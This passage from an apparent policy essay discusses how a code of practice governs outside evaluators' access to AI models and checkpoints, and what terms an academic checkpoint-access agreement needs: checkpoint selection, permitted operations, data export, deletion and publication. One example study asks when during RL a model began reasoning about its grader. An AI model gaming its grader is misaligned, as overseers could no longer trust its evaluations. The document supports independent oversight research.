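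Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before its release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators. These evaluators should get adequate access, which may include activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. After release, a suitable number of independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards.

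The Code's access provisions probably do not cover most intermediate checkpoints. They refer to "model versions", and the glossary singles out those that are most advanced, have few or no safeguards, or are in wide use. A late checkpoint from before safety training might count as a version with few safeguards, but one from the middle of pretraining almost certainly would not. Charnock and colleagues infer from the same provisions that signatories likely need to provide checkpoints, but the text gives only limited support for this. The Code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points during development, but a company can run these itself and then delete the checkpoint.

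The Code's *security* provisions fit stored checkpoints much better. Companies must keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the files and limit who can use them. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if at least one model with public weights is more capable, which would probably cover many early checkpoints. For a capable late checkpoint, however, the Code makes the file more burdensome to keep and, in most cases, doesn't require the company to let outsiders study it, so academics who want access will usually have to negotiate it.

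### Terms of an access agreement

Suppose a university group wants to learn when, during RL, a model began to reason about its grader. The agreement should first settle which checkpoints the group may use and who chooses them. If the developer picks four, it could leave out the one with the most embarrassing result. It is better to give the group a complete list of stored checkpoints, with the stage and position of each, and let it choose. The agreement should identify each file by its hash and require the developer to keep it until other researchers have had time to check the result. Charnock and colleagues stress that independent replication requires stable access to the same model.

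The access agreement should specify the permitted operations in more detail than "grey-box access". Evaluators and researchers may need to read chains of thought, obtain log-probabilities and apply a probe at one layer. The agreement should say whether they may also change activations or fine-tune the model, how much computing time they get, and who deletes any fine-tuned copies. It should also set a deadline for the developer to review new code, because the developer could otherwise stop a study by taking too long.

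*What may leave* should cover both the volume and the type of data. The group might be allowed to take out tables of rates and a fixed number of transcripts, but no activations or weights. A developer wants to inspect outgoing files for stolen weights, but the Code tells companies not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluations without the evaluators' permission. The parties could allow an automatic check of file size and format, or have someone independent inspect the files.

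The agreement also needs an end date for access, logins that expire automatically, and a deadline for destroying remaining data, including documents, which people easily forget. Hurel and colleagues mention a company under contract with Anthropic that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, although there is no evidence of malicious use. A short period of renewed access after the first draft would let the group answer reviewers' questions.

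*Publication* is the term most likely to cause a dispute, so both sides should agree on it before anyone sees a result. The developer could be allowed to correct factual errors and remove details that would help an attacker, but not to suppress an unwelcome finding. For evaluators who test released models, the Code lets companies delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases such as when the findings would materially increase a serious risk. The same limit would make sense for checkpoint research. If exact step numbers would reveal too much about the training method, the researchers could report that the behaviour appeared "60% of the way through RL", which is precise enough for most readers.
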